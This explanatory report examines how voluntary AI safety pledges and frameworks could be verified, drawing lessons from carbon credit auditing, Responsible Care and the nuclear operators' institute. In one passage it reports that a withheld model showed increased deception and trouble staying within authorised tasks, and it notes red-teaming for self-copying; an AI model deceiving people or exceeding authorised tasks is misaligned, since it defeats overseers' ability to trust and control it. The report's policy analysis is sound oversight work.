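# Verifying Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Without Binding Enforcement

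## Voluntary AI safety pledges and the carbon credit market

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise that no law requires an AI company to make or keep. Since 2023, most frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the best current performance, have made several. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, publish the test results and, in extreme cases, stop work on them. Most of these promises lack binding enforcement, meaning that no court or regulator can compel a company to keep them or punish it for failing. Outsiders must rely mostly on a company's own account to judge whether it kept its promises.

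Buyers in the voluntary carbon market have had a similar difficulty for much longer. No law requires them to buy carbon credits, each of which represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Because nobody can see a tonne that was never emitted, people in that market set up auditors, public registries, ratings and supervisory bodies to vouch for it, and they have since had to repair parts of that system.

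### The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments at the White House, according to the government fact sheet archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, with attention to biological and chemical risks, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so copying them copies the model), and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four promises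 were to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, to publish a report with each significant new release, to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Commitments that mention particular models cover only models more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the best. The companies also intended the commitments to lapse once regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration presented the commitments as a first step and wrote in the same document that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement.

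The 2023 commitments don't assign anyone outside a company to check whether it kept its eight promises, and the word "auditor" does not appear in them. The outsiders they do include examine only the models. Independent experts take part in red-teaming, bounty hunters look for flaws, and the public can read the reports.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. At the time, the White House called the pledges "an important bridge to government action". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House.

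By then there was a second joint pledge, which was more international and much more specific. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included most of the big American developers, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each organisation agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. In it, the organisation would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. The signatories also committed "not to develop or deploy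 a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk back below the threshold.

The companies set these thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they explain the change publicly.

The Seoul text is noncommittal about outside checking. Signatories promise public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. The text doesn't specify who judges that proportion, so in practice the company decides. Signatories should still share more detailed information that cannot be made public with trusted actors, "as appropriate". Under the eighth and last paragraph, each company is to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing its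 models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company could satisfy this paragraph by explaining that no outsider checks its adherence.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publicly states which risks it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework that September. Many of the others came out around the French summit of February 2025. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from Paris that week, lists new or revised documents from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42.

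Publishing a safety framework is the part of the Seoul pledge that anyone can check online. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories (the original sixteen and four that joined later) had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six of them (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published no such framework, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

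Most frameworks follow the same reasoning. The company describes how a model could contribute to a disaster, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. It then names the capability a model would need to do this, tests its models for it at set times, and ties safeguards to the results. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR quotes, has two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

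By METR's count, all twelve frameworks include safeguards for deployment, but only nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

All twelve also address accountability, which METR defines as intentions to set up internal and external oversight. How much outside checking this involves depends on the detailed terms. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which the company calls its "voluntary framework", commits Anthropic to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic commits to an outside review of a report if it covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with the power to elect most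 of the company's board, asks for one. Separately, about once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedures, an assessment that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". When Anthropic introduced the risk reports in February 2026, GovAI welcomed the gain in transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

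A developer can also easily amend its own framework. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework since 2023. In the older versions, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that unconditional promise in the February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An outsider checking Anthropic's conduct therefore first has to establish which version applied at the time.

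California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The statute specifies what the framework must cover, including how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, but lets the developer choose the thresholds.

The most recent joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements but calls for an independent external auditor.

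### The life of a carbon credit

Carbon markets come in two kinds. In a compliance market, a government caps emissions and polluters trade the permits they need to stay within the law. In the voluntary market, companies and individuals buy credits by choice, often so that they can call a product or a flight carbon neutral. The voluntary market stayed small for decades, then grew tenfold in five years to about $2 billion in 2021.

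*The Voluntary Carbon Market* (Battocletti, Enriques and Romano, 2024) illustrates how a credit is created with a hypothetical developer who plants a million trees that together absorb 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a figure chosen for simplicity. The developer first chooses a standard-setter, the private organisation whose rules the project will follow and whose label the credits will carry. By one count, the two largest, Verra and Gold Standard, issued 83 per cent and 12 per cent of all registered credits in 2021. The developer also needs a methodology, an approved method for calculating how a given type of project affects the climate. Hundreds are in use because different types of project, such as tree planting, cookstoves and landfill gas, need different methods.

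Next the developer writes a project design document, which describes the project and forecasts how many tonnes it will avoid or remove. The forecast depends on the baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project, because credits represent the difference between the baseline and what actually happens. If the developer plants the trees on bare land where nothing would have grown, the baseline is zero and 100 tonnes of uptake earn 100 credits. If scrub would have grown back by itself and absorbed 30 tonnes, the project should earn 70 credits.

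A related condition is additionality, which requires that the reduction would not have happened without the money from credits. A developer who would have planted the trees anyway, for timber or because a law required it, cannot legitimately sell credits for them.

The baseline is a modest problem for a removal project like this one, but a large one for a project that consists of preventing something. The Katingan Mentaya project in Indonesia protects more than 150,000 hectares of peat forest, and its developers say that this generates 7.5 million credits a year. In their baseline, plantation companies would have cleared the forest and drained the peat to grow acacia for paper. At an assumed five dollars a credit, the claim is worth $37.5 million a year. Buyers have included Shell and Volkswagen. Critics say nobody ever planned to convert the land. Anyone can visit the forest, but a visit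 cannot establish what would have happened to it without the project.

After finishing the design document, the developer chooses an auditor (a "validation and verification body") from the standard-setter's list of accredited firms and pays for the audit. Before the project starts, the auditor validates the design document by checking that the plan and baseline meet the standard-setter's rules. Once the project is running, the auditor verifies the results. It visits the site, reviews the data, confirms that the trees exist and are absorbing as much carbon as the developer claims, and writes up its findings.

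The standard-setter reviews the auditor's work and decides how many credits the project has earned. It charges the developer a fee that rises with the number of credits. Under Verra's 2020 schedule, the fee was $5 for 100 credits and $139,100 for a million. The standard-setter then issues the credits on its registry, a public record in which every credit has its own serial number. The process usually takes between eighteen months and six years from the first feasibility study to issuance.

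The credits can now be traded, mostly in private deals through brokers. Suppose a manufacturer emits 100 tonnes in making a product and buys all 100 credits. It retires them, which means the registry marks their serial numbers as used so that nobody can sell or claim them again. The manufacturer then advertises the product as carbon neutral.

For most of its history, the market ran on developers, auditors and standard-setters alone. Two other kinds of organisation joined later. Independent raters such as Sylvera and BeZero Carbon, which grade projects without taking part in their certification, appeared around 2020. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which now sets quality criteria for the standard-setters, grew out of a private task force with some 250 member organisations. In July 2021, according to Brookings' *A framework to ensure that voluntary carbon markets will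 truly help combat climate change*, the task force proposed a set of "Core Carbon Principles" for credits and announced that it was working to establish a global governance body. That body became the Integrity Council, which had draft principles out for comment by September 2022.

### Why set the two side by side

In both cases a private party makes a claim that outsiders cannot easily check, and it gains from being believed.

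A carbon developer knows far more than any buyer about what would have happened to its land without the project. Brookings even says that only the firms know their projects' true baselines, and that an outside expert would need a lot of time and money to determine them. Buyers may not question these baselines. As Battocletti and colleagues observe, a company that wants to call its product carbon neutral is happy to get more credits per dollar, and a traveller who pays a few dollars to offset a flight feels good about it as long as nobody proves the credit worthless.

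A frontier developer has a comparable information advantage over outsiders. Researchers can probe a model once it is on sale, but they cannot see the version that existed before safeguards were added, the tests the company ran and chose not to report, or how well the company protects the weights. The company still has reasons to want a good safety reputation with customers, prospective engineers, and legislators deciding whether to regulate. Wildeford counts this reputational stake as one of the strengths of voluntary commitments, since a company that backslides risks public anger and government action. He also points out that a company can withdraw at any time, for any reason, and may face no consequences if nobody is paying attention.

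The law plays a limited role in both AI safety pledges and the carbon credit market. In the United States, Battocletti and colleagues explain, the commodity futures regulator may have authority to prosecute fraud in carbon credits, and consumer protection law forbids some crude deceptions, such as selling a reduction that the law already required. Neither defines what makes a credit good, so people in the market had to work that out themselves and then persuade one another that the work was honest. AI companies and their critics are at an earlier stage of the same process. They have a set of published frameworks, a few outside reviewers and, since September 2026, a promise to bring in auditors.

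### Verification and enforcement

Discussions of AI pledges often confuse verification with enforcement. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, while enforcement means using legal power to make someone keep a promise or obey a rule, or to punish them when they do not.

Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic had to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. Anyone with the dated records could check whether it did. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that, among other shortfalls, it had finished the latest round of evaluations three days late. An outside auditor could have made the same check from the same records, and readers would then not have had to rely on the company's word alone. Anthropic judged that the lapse had posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval to six months,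 reasoning that rushed tests are worse. That may well have been sensible, but even with an audit, nobody outside the company could have made it keep to three months.

In the enforcement example, a political consultant used AI to clone President Biden's voice and sent robocalls discouraging voters from taking part in New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services in the United States, fined him $6 million, and the company that carried the calls faced a $1 million fine for failing to verify caller identities. As Wildeford recounts, the Commission relied on a 1991 law that forbids robocalls with a prerecorded voice unless the recipient has consented. The Commission could therefore act even though the consultant had made no pledge about AI.

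## Why a company might keep a promise that nobody can enforce

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no fine, but its reputation may suffer if people find out. Whether that risk makes the company keep its commitment depends on how the expected loss compares with what it would give up by complying.

### The arithmetic of a broken promise

Call the cost of keeping a promise c. For a developer that has promised to finish its safety tests before a release, c might be the revenue it gives up during the delay. Call the loss it suffers if a breach becomes known L, and the chance of that happening p. By breaking the promise the company saves c and expects to lose p times L. If it cares only about money, it keeps the promise when

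c < p × L

Suppose the delay costs $200 million and exposure would cost $1 billion. The company then keeps its promise only if p is above 0.2. (These are made-up figures that show how the parts fit together, and they don't describe any real developer.)

If only an outside auditor could expose the breach, p is the chance that the auditor sees it, that the auditor reports it honestly, and that the report reaches people who can react, such as customers, insurers or legislators. The three chances multiply, so if each is 0.5, p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. Breaking the promise then costs the company $125 million on average and saves it $200 million, so the company breaks it. If the auditor becomes more independent and reports honestly 90 per cent of the time, while nothing else changes, p rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. The expected loss rises to $225 million, and the company keeps the promise.

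If the auditor misses half of all breaches and half of its reports reach nobody who matters, p is only 0.25 even when the auditor is perfectly honest, and a promise fails if keeping it costs more than $250 million.

In frontier AI, p is probably low now because outsiders see so little of what happens inside a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a developer does grant deeper access, it can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. An outsider is therefore unlikely to see a breach, and one who does may not be free to report it.

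The illustration leaves out employees and journalists, who might expose a breach without any auditor. It treats the company as a single decision-maker that considers only money, although some executives will keep a promise because they believe in it and others will break it because their bonus depends on the launch. The inequality also includes only the company's own loss. If a breach helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm could far exceed anything the company has to lose.

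It also assumes that the auditor never accuses an honest company. Suppose a company that keeps its promise still has a 5 per cent chance of a false and equally damaging report. Keeping the promise then lowers the chance of damage from 0.225 to 0.05, which is worth $175 million to the company. Because keeping it costs $200 million, the company again does better by breaking it. Too many false accusations weaken the incentive to keep the promise, as missed breaches do.

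### What a reputation is worth

Much of L is future business. A company that deals with the same customers and governments year after year has more to lose from one exposed lie than a company making a single sale. Suppose a reputation for safety earns a developer an extra $100 million a year, and the developer discounts future income at 10 per cent a year. If the extra income lasts indefinitely, the reputation is worth $1 billion today, which is the value of L in the example above. If the managers expect it to last only three more years, the reputation is worth about $249 million, and they would keep the $200 million promise only if the chance of exposure were above 80 per cent.

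Managers who think the next few years will settle who leads the industry may reason this way. Competition also raises c. Wildeford describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma: all of them would be better off if all were careful, but a company that is less careful than its rivals can move faster and take their customers. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its unconditional promise in February 2026.

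An outsider can learn something about a company's intentions from what it is willing to pay for. A costly signal is an action that is worth paying for if a company is trustworthy but not if it is untrustworthy. Suppose that public trust is worth $300 million to any developer. A strict security audit costs a careful developer $100 million, but costs a careless one $500 million because it has to rebuild its systems first. Only the careful developer will apply, so passing the audit is evidence that a developer is careful. If the "audit" only requires publishing a document that costs $1 million to write, both developers will publish one and the public cannot use it to tell them apart.

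In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King draw on the economist Michael Spence for four conditions under which joining an industry scheme sends such a signal. Membership must be too expensive for poor performers. Good performers must gain more from joining than they pay. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. And outsiders must be able to reward or punish companies individually, for instance by choosing whose products to buy.

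Outsiders often can't do that, because they can't tell the companies apart. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the founding chairman of the nuclear operators' institute said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". A shared reputation gives companies a reason to set up a common scheme, but it also tempts each of them to leave the hard work to the others, which economists call free-riding. If a scandal costs an industry $1 billion and five companies share the loss equally, the culprit bears only $200 million of it. In the example above, the culprit would then lose no more than it had saved, even if it were certain to be exposed.

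American chemical companies had good reason to act together, because an accident at one could lower the share prices of the others. Barnett and King measured how far blame spread after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 by comparing how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the next five days with what the market would have predicted. Before December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 3,000 people, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share price. In the five years after Bhopal it cost them about 1.1 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent that the company responsible for an average accident lost over the whole period.

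### Responsible Care

The American chemical manufacturers' trade association adopted the Responsible Care codes in the late 1980s and made them a condition of membership. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. Each company chose its own targets, much as frontier developers now choose their own risk thresholds. Each year it graded its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one, partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

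King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Companies that were dirty for their line of business were more likely to be members, which is consistent with membership giving cover to those who needed it. Members then cleaned up no faster than non-members. In some models they cleaned up more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report progress while doing no better than companies that had promised nothing.

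In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out that companies choose whether to join, so a simple comparison can confuse the scheme's effect with the kind of company it attracts. The model that controls for fixed differences addresses this, but it relies on the few plants whose membership changed. Their own study predicted a plant's membership partly from the characteristics of its owner's other plants, which could affect the owner's decision to join without directly affecting that plant's pollution. In the version published in 2013, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the scheme. That increase is equal to about four years of the average decline among all the plants.

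The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. Using a second method, they estimated only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A difference in p could explain why the scheme did better here. An explosion makes the news, whereas economists needed years of data to establish that members' plants polluted more than they should. A plant also pays for its own accidents in repairs and lost production, so preventing them costs it less on balance.

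Barnett and King found that once Responsible Care existed, an average accident had a negligible effect on other companies' share prices, and that this was because accidents at member companies had become less damaging to the rest of the industry. They suggest that better information was the cause. Members had given thousands of plant tours and helped one another respond to emergencies, so an accident was no longer a shock. A less charitable explanation is that the scheme reassured people, which lowered the industry's L and so reduced the pressure on members to cut their emissions. We can't tell from the share prices which explanation is right, and if membership did prevent accidents, some of the reassurance was justified.

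From 2005 the association stopped relying on self-assessment and required every member to be audited by accredited outside firms, with the first round due by the end of 2007 and certificates renewed every three years. If a lack of checking had been the main problem, the audits should have improved members' performance, but two studies found no statistically significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' emissions before and after the change with those of other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for the probability and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

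The most likely reason is that the auditors checked only procedures. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in an early draft of the emissions study that a certified company had to have a management system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. Anthropic's promised annual review has a similar limit, because it also covers only procedures. A second explanation in the draft is that laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so members and non-members had to do many of the same things anyway.

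King himself was more hopeful about the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that more recent research seemed to show a positive effect, citing evidence that members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste. But he put a direct way to punish non-compliance first among the requirements for an effective scheme, ahead of impartial checking.

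### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. INPO is the usual example of successful industry self-regulation. Every American utility that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it.

According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), its teams periodically visit each plant and give it a numerical rating. The teams include staff from other utilities, which lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The reports are confidential, but the industry's collective insurer can read those of the utilities it covers. If a utility does not respond, INPO takes the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member. Suspension would make it hard for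 a utility to get insurance, and therefore to keep operating. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, a plant's rating also affects its insurance premium and coverage, and pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown. King and Lenox report that INPO twice disclosed its own assessment to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

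INPO scores well on every part of p in the earlier arithmetic. People who run reactors know where to look for trouble in someone else's. They have a reason to report it, because an accident there would hurt their own plant. The report goes to an insurer that can charge more or refuse cover, so it can have consequences without becoming public.

The industry's record improved a great deal. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their former levels.

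These are INPO's own figures, and they have no comparison group because every American nuclear utility joined. The regulator also changed its behaviour in the same years. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell describe how it increased inspections after Three Mile Island, and how its closer monitoring led to shutdowns lasting several years at plants it considered unsafe. Operators also lengthened the planned interval between refuellings from 12 to 18 months, which raises output regardless of safety. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Its evaluations also did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002 it reported on damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant, which it blamed on shortfalls in safety culture.

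INPO also asks for safety measures that largely pay for themselves. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A utility that prevents a few of these shutdowns has recovered much of what it spent on safety. Some AI safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft, may pay for themselves in the same way, but holding back a finished model while a rival sells one does not.

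After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered whether offshore drilling should copy INPO. It concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. It also judged Responsible Care more favourably than the emissions studies justify, and attributed the programme's success largely to peer pressure among executives. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission recognised that oil companies, like nuclear utilities, depend on government permission and on the reputation of their worst performer. But nuclear power was unusually easy to organise because it had only 26 utilities, running reactors on 66 sites. King and Lenox add that regulation had dampened competition between the utilities, and that the regulator stood behind INPO as what the political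 scientist Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Frontier developers are also few, and a disaster at one would probably hurt the rest. But they compete much harder with one another, and no such regulator backs their voluntary pledges.

Newcomers may not join at all. Camacho found that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, many of them start-ups, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and one said it was too early to commit before it knew how the regulator would oversee small reactors. These companies have never seen INPO's methods save them money, and an industry consultant told Camacho that they are more likely to see those methods as red tape. If one of them has an accident, the utilities that have followed INPO's standards for decades will share the blame.

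### Two AI companies that bore a cost

Frontier AI has no equivalent of these studies yet, but companies have given something up in individual cases, most notably in two from 2026.

On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had called off the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed increased deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

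OpenAI appears to have given up weeks of sales in a fiercely competitive market because of its own rules, but c may have been smaller than it looks. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved it for commercial reasons alone. The gap was also short, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Moreover, the public knows only about the model that OpenAI held back. If OpenAI had released another model that failed the same tests, outsiders might never have learned of the failure. An auditor with access to the test results for every model, released or not, could tell whether OpenAI applies its standards consistently.

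Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon hurt the company more, or at least more visibly. The company sought assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a security danger. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the company had asked for a rehearing. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk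 Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

A company that didn't mean what it said about these uses could have dropped the demand and avoided the designation, so Anthropic's persistence serves partly as a costly signal. Google, by contrast, dropped a similar promise. Wildeford recalls that it pledged in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

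There are reasons to discount the signal. Anthropic may not have expected so severe a response when it first asked for assurances, and a company cannot send a signal by accepting a loss it did not foresee. Its stand may also have won it goodwill among customers and engineers, which would offset part of the loss. Most importantly, the dispute was public. Once it reached the courts, journalists and Anthropic's own staff would have noticed any retreat, so p was high. Most promises in a safety framework concern tests and security measures that outsiders never see, so Anthropic's firmness towards the Pentagon is weak evidence about whether it keeps those promises.

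The case also shows that a company can suffer for keeping a promise, since the penalty came from a powerful customer that objected to the restriction itself. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer needs some such influence to keep any promise about how customers use its models, so the ruling raises c for every company that makes such a promise and hopes to sell to the Pentagon.

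## Turning a pledge into a claim that can be checked

A company risks its reputation by breaking a promise only if outsiders can tell that it has done so. That depends first on what the company claimed, because an auditor cannot later fix a claim that can't be checked. Carbon credits tend to go wrong because they claim an exact tonnage based on an estimate of something nobody can observe, whereas many AI pledges are worded so loosely that no observation could contradict them.

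### How a correct audit can approve worthless credits

The number of credits a project earns is the result of a subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions − leakage

Leakage means emissions that the project pushes elsewhere, as when loggers who cannot enter one forest cut down the next one.

Suppose a developer protects a forest and claims a baseline of 100,000 tonnes. Farmers still clear part of the forest, which releases 60,000 tonnes, and there is no leakage, so the developer receives 40,000 credits. If the forest would have released only 66,000 tonnes without the project, then the project prevented 6,000 tonnes of emissions, and the other 34,000 credits don't correspond to any reduction.

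The auditor may have made no mistakes. The developer followed an approved methodology, satellite images confirm the 60,000 tonnes, and the subtraction is correct. Only the baseline is wrong, and nobody could measure it. Overstating it by about half multiplied the credits by almost seven because the project's real effect was small compared with the forest's total emissions. Leakage matters for the same reason. If 3,000 tonnes of emissions moved outside the project area, half the real benefit would disappear, but the developer would still collect 37,000 credits.

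If a project fails the additionality test altogether, the true baseline equals the actual emissions and none of the credits is real.

### What happened to the forests

Many developers of forest projects set their baselines by extrapolating from past deforestation, then kept them for ten years. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) compared such forecasts with what later happened, starting with 27 REDD+ projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. REDD+ projects earn credits by reducing deforestation and forest degradation.

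They used a technique called synthetic control. For each project, they selected areas in the same country with similar terrain and deforestation pressure. They then weighted those areas so that their combined forest loss matched the project area's loss before the project began. After the start date, the combined loss serves as an estimate of what the project area would have lost without the project.

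Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 with enough public data, developers had forecast 89 million credits by 2020, but comparison with the control areas supported 5.5 million. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions. *Science* published a revised version of the study in August 2023, and Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports its main result, that about 94 per cent of the credits did not represent real reductions.

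West and colleagues offer three explanations for the high baselines. Developers may have misjudged the future in good faith, the ten-year rule may have kept baselines in place after conditions changed, or developers may have inflated the baselines to sell more credits. An auditor who checks the paperwork against the methodology would have trouble telling these explanations apart.

Verra, which certified the projects and earns a fee on each credit, rejected the study. In *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), its reviewers objected that the final analysis covered only 24 of 93 registered projects, and that some control areas were hundreds of kilometres from the project, in places with different forests, farming and access to markets. They also argued that because Verra requires a project's land to be fully forested at the start, a search for places with a similar history would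 tend to find forests that nobody was threatening, whereas developers choose their sites because a threat is approaching.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed case in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. One of them sat on an advisory group for Verra's standard. For one project in the rainforest of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three of the four control areas were in savanna woodland, and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. When they applied two stricter tests of whether the controls tracked the projects before the projects started, 24 of 30 project areas failed at least one. Removing one filter from the method reversed the result for seven areas.

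They also worked out how errors in the satellite data would distort the comparison. Suppose the satellites detect a share *d* of real clearing and wrongly report clearing on a share *f* of standing forest. The measured difference between two areas of equal size is then (*d* − *f*) times the true difference. The data's own providers put *d* at 0.83 and *f* at 0.002 for wet tropical forest, so the measured benefit is 17 per cent too low. Another study found values of 0.19 and 0.08 in drier parts of Africa, which would make the measured benefit 89 per cent too low.

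Finally, Mitchard and colleagues found two calculation errors. West's team had compared real reductions with the number of credits developers forecast, rather than the smaller number Verra issued, and had used the wrong deforestation totals when converting hectares into tonnes. Correcting both raises the share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent.

Some of these objections matter more than others. Even with the calculation errors corrected, nine credits in ten lack support. If the satellite error for wet forests applied everywhere, the supported share would rise only to about 12 per cent. But in the dry African forests, the error could be large enough to make a successful project look like a failure, so the study provides little evidence about projects there. The distance between projects and their control areas is a less serious problem. *The REDD controversy*, by the carbon credit rating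 company Calyx Global, points out that a remote area can still serve as a control if its rate and pattern of deforestation match the project's. The failed tests cast doubt on whether they matched.

Later work used other methods and reached similar totals. A 2022 study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, which Verra's reviewers had called "mostly reliable", compared many small plots inside and outside the projects and found a larger benefit. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) converted that study's results into credits and found that 42 per cent were real across 35 projects, so most credits had no reduction behind them even according to the study that Verra preferred. For the 26 projects that West's team had also studied, Guizar-Coutiño's data supported 18.5 per cent of the credits and West's supported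 10.5 per cent.

In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries, which partly answers the complaint about sample size. They could match only 13.2 per cent of the reported credits to forest that the projects had preserved, according to the science magazine Eos.

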